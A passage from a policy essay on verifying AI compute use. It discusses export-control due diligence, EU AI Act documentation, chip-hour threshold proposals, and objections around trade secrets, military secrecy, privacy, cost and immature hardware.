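Other US duties have a similar focus. The government requires recipients of some chips sold to China to screen their own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required chip factories to vet new customers more closely and report on transactions with some of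 them. The November rule tightened parts of that system. The resulting records could help inspectors build an inventory, since they show where chips went and who bought them.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to recording how chips are used. It requires developers to notify the Commission of the largest models and to document the computing used to train general-purpose models. But developers write this documentation themselves, and it describes a model rather than every hour of a data centre's work, so it would not reveal a second training run.

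Everything else in this section is a proposal, including the chained logs, the independent recorders, the outside copies and the limits on gaps.

### Secrecy, cost and unfinished hardware

Companies would object that a detailed log could expose their trade secrets. Model weights and training methods are worth billions, and the inspectors might include a rival government. Many checks, however, do not need this information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies only add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at data or code. If the threshold were 5.6 million chip-hours, the first warning might come at 2.8 million. When inspectors need to test a model, a trusted cluster can run the test and release only a yes or no.

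That protection weakens if the answer is "no" or unclear, because inspectors will then want more detail. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some training data. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how much more information inspectors may extract during an investigation.

Military secrecy is harder to deal with, because an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Both could retaliate against an attack, so the reply is persuasive for the largest powers but much less so for a weaker state. Iran, for example, has withheld the location of its uranium after two bombing campaigns that it could not prevent. Governments may also refuse to log classified work. They could place it on separate chips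 that are exempt from logging, but the number of exempt chips would need a limit so that they could not be used to hide a training run.

Ordinary users also have a privacy interest, because a record of everything a model was asked would be a powerful surveillance tool. Baker and colleagues suggest protections such as exempting small users, storing only a random sample, or letting large customers keep their own data until inspectors ask for it. They also limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Power readings and chip-hours contain no conversations, so a rule could require that they be stored for a long time and prompts only very briefly.

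The cost depends on which records the rule requires. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month adds only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it, and cloud companies already collect much of the basic information for their own purposes. Sensors cost more because there could be millions of them. Using one per rack would reduce the number but lead to larger errors. Exact repeatability may be the most expensive requirement if it slows training as much as it did for Donaghy and colleagues.

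The objection that the hardware is not ready is largely correct. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that operators could get around the on-chip and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress, which is a good reason not to base a treaty on those devices alone. It is a weaker reason to delay the inventory, because an inventory needs no new technology and becomes harder to establish with every shipment of uncounted chips.
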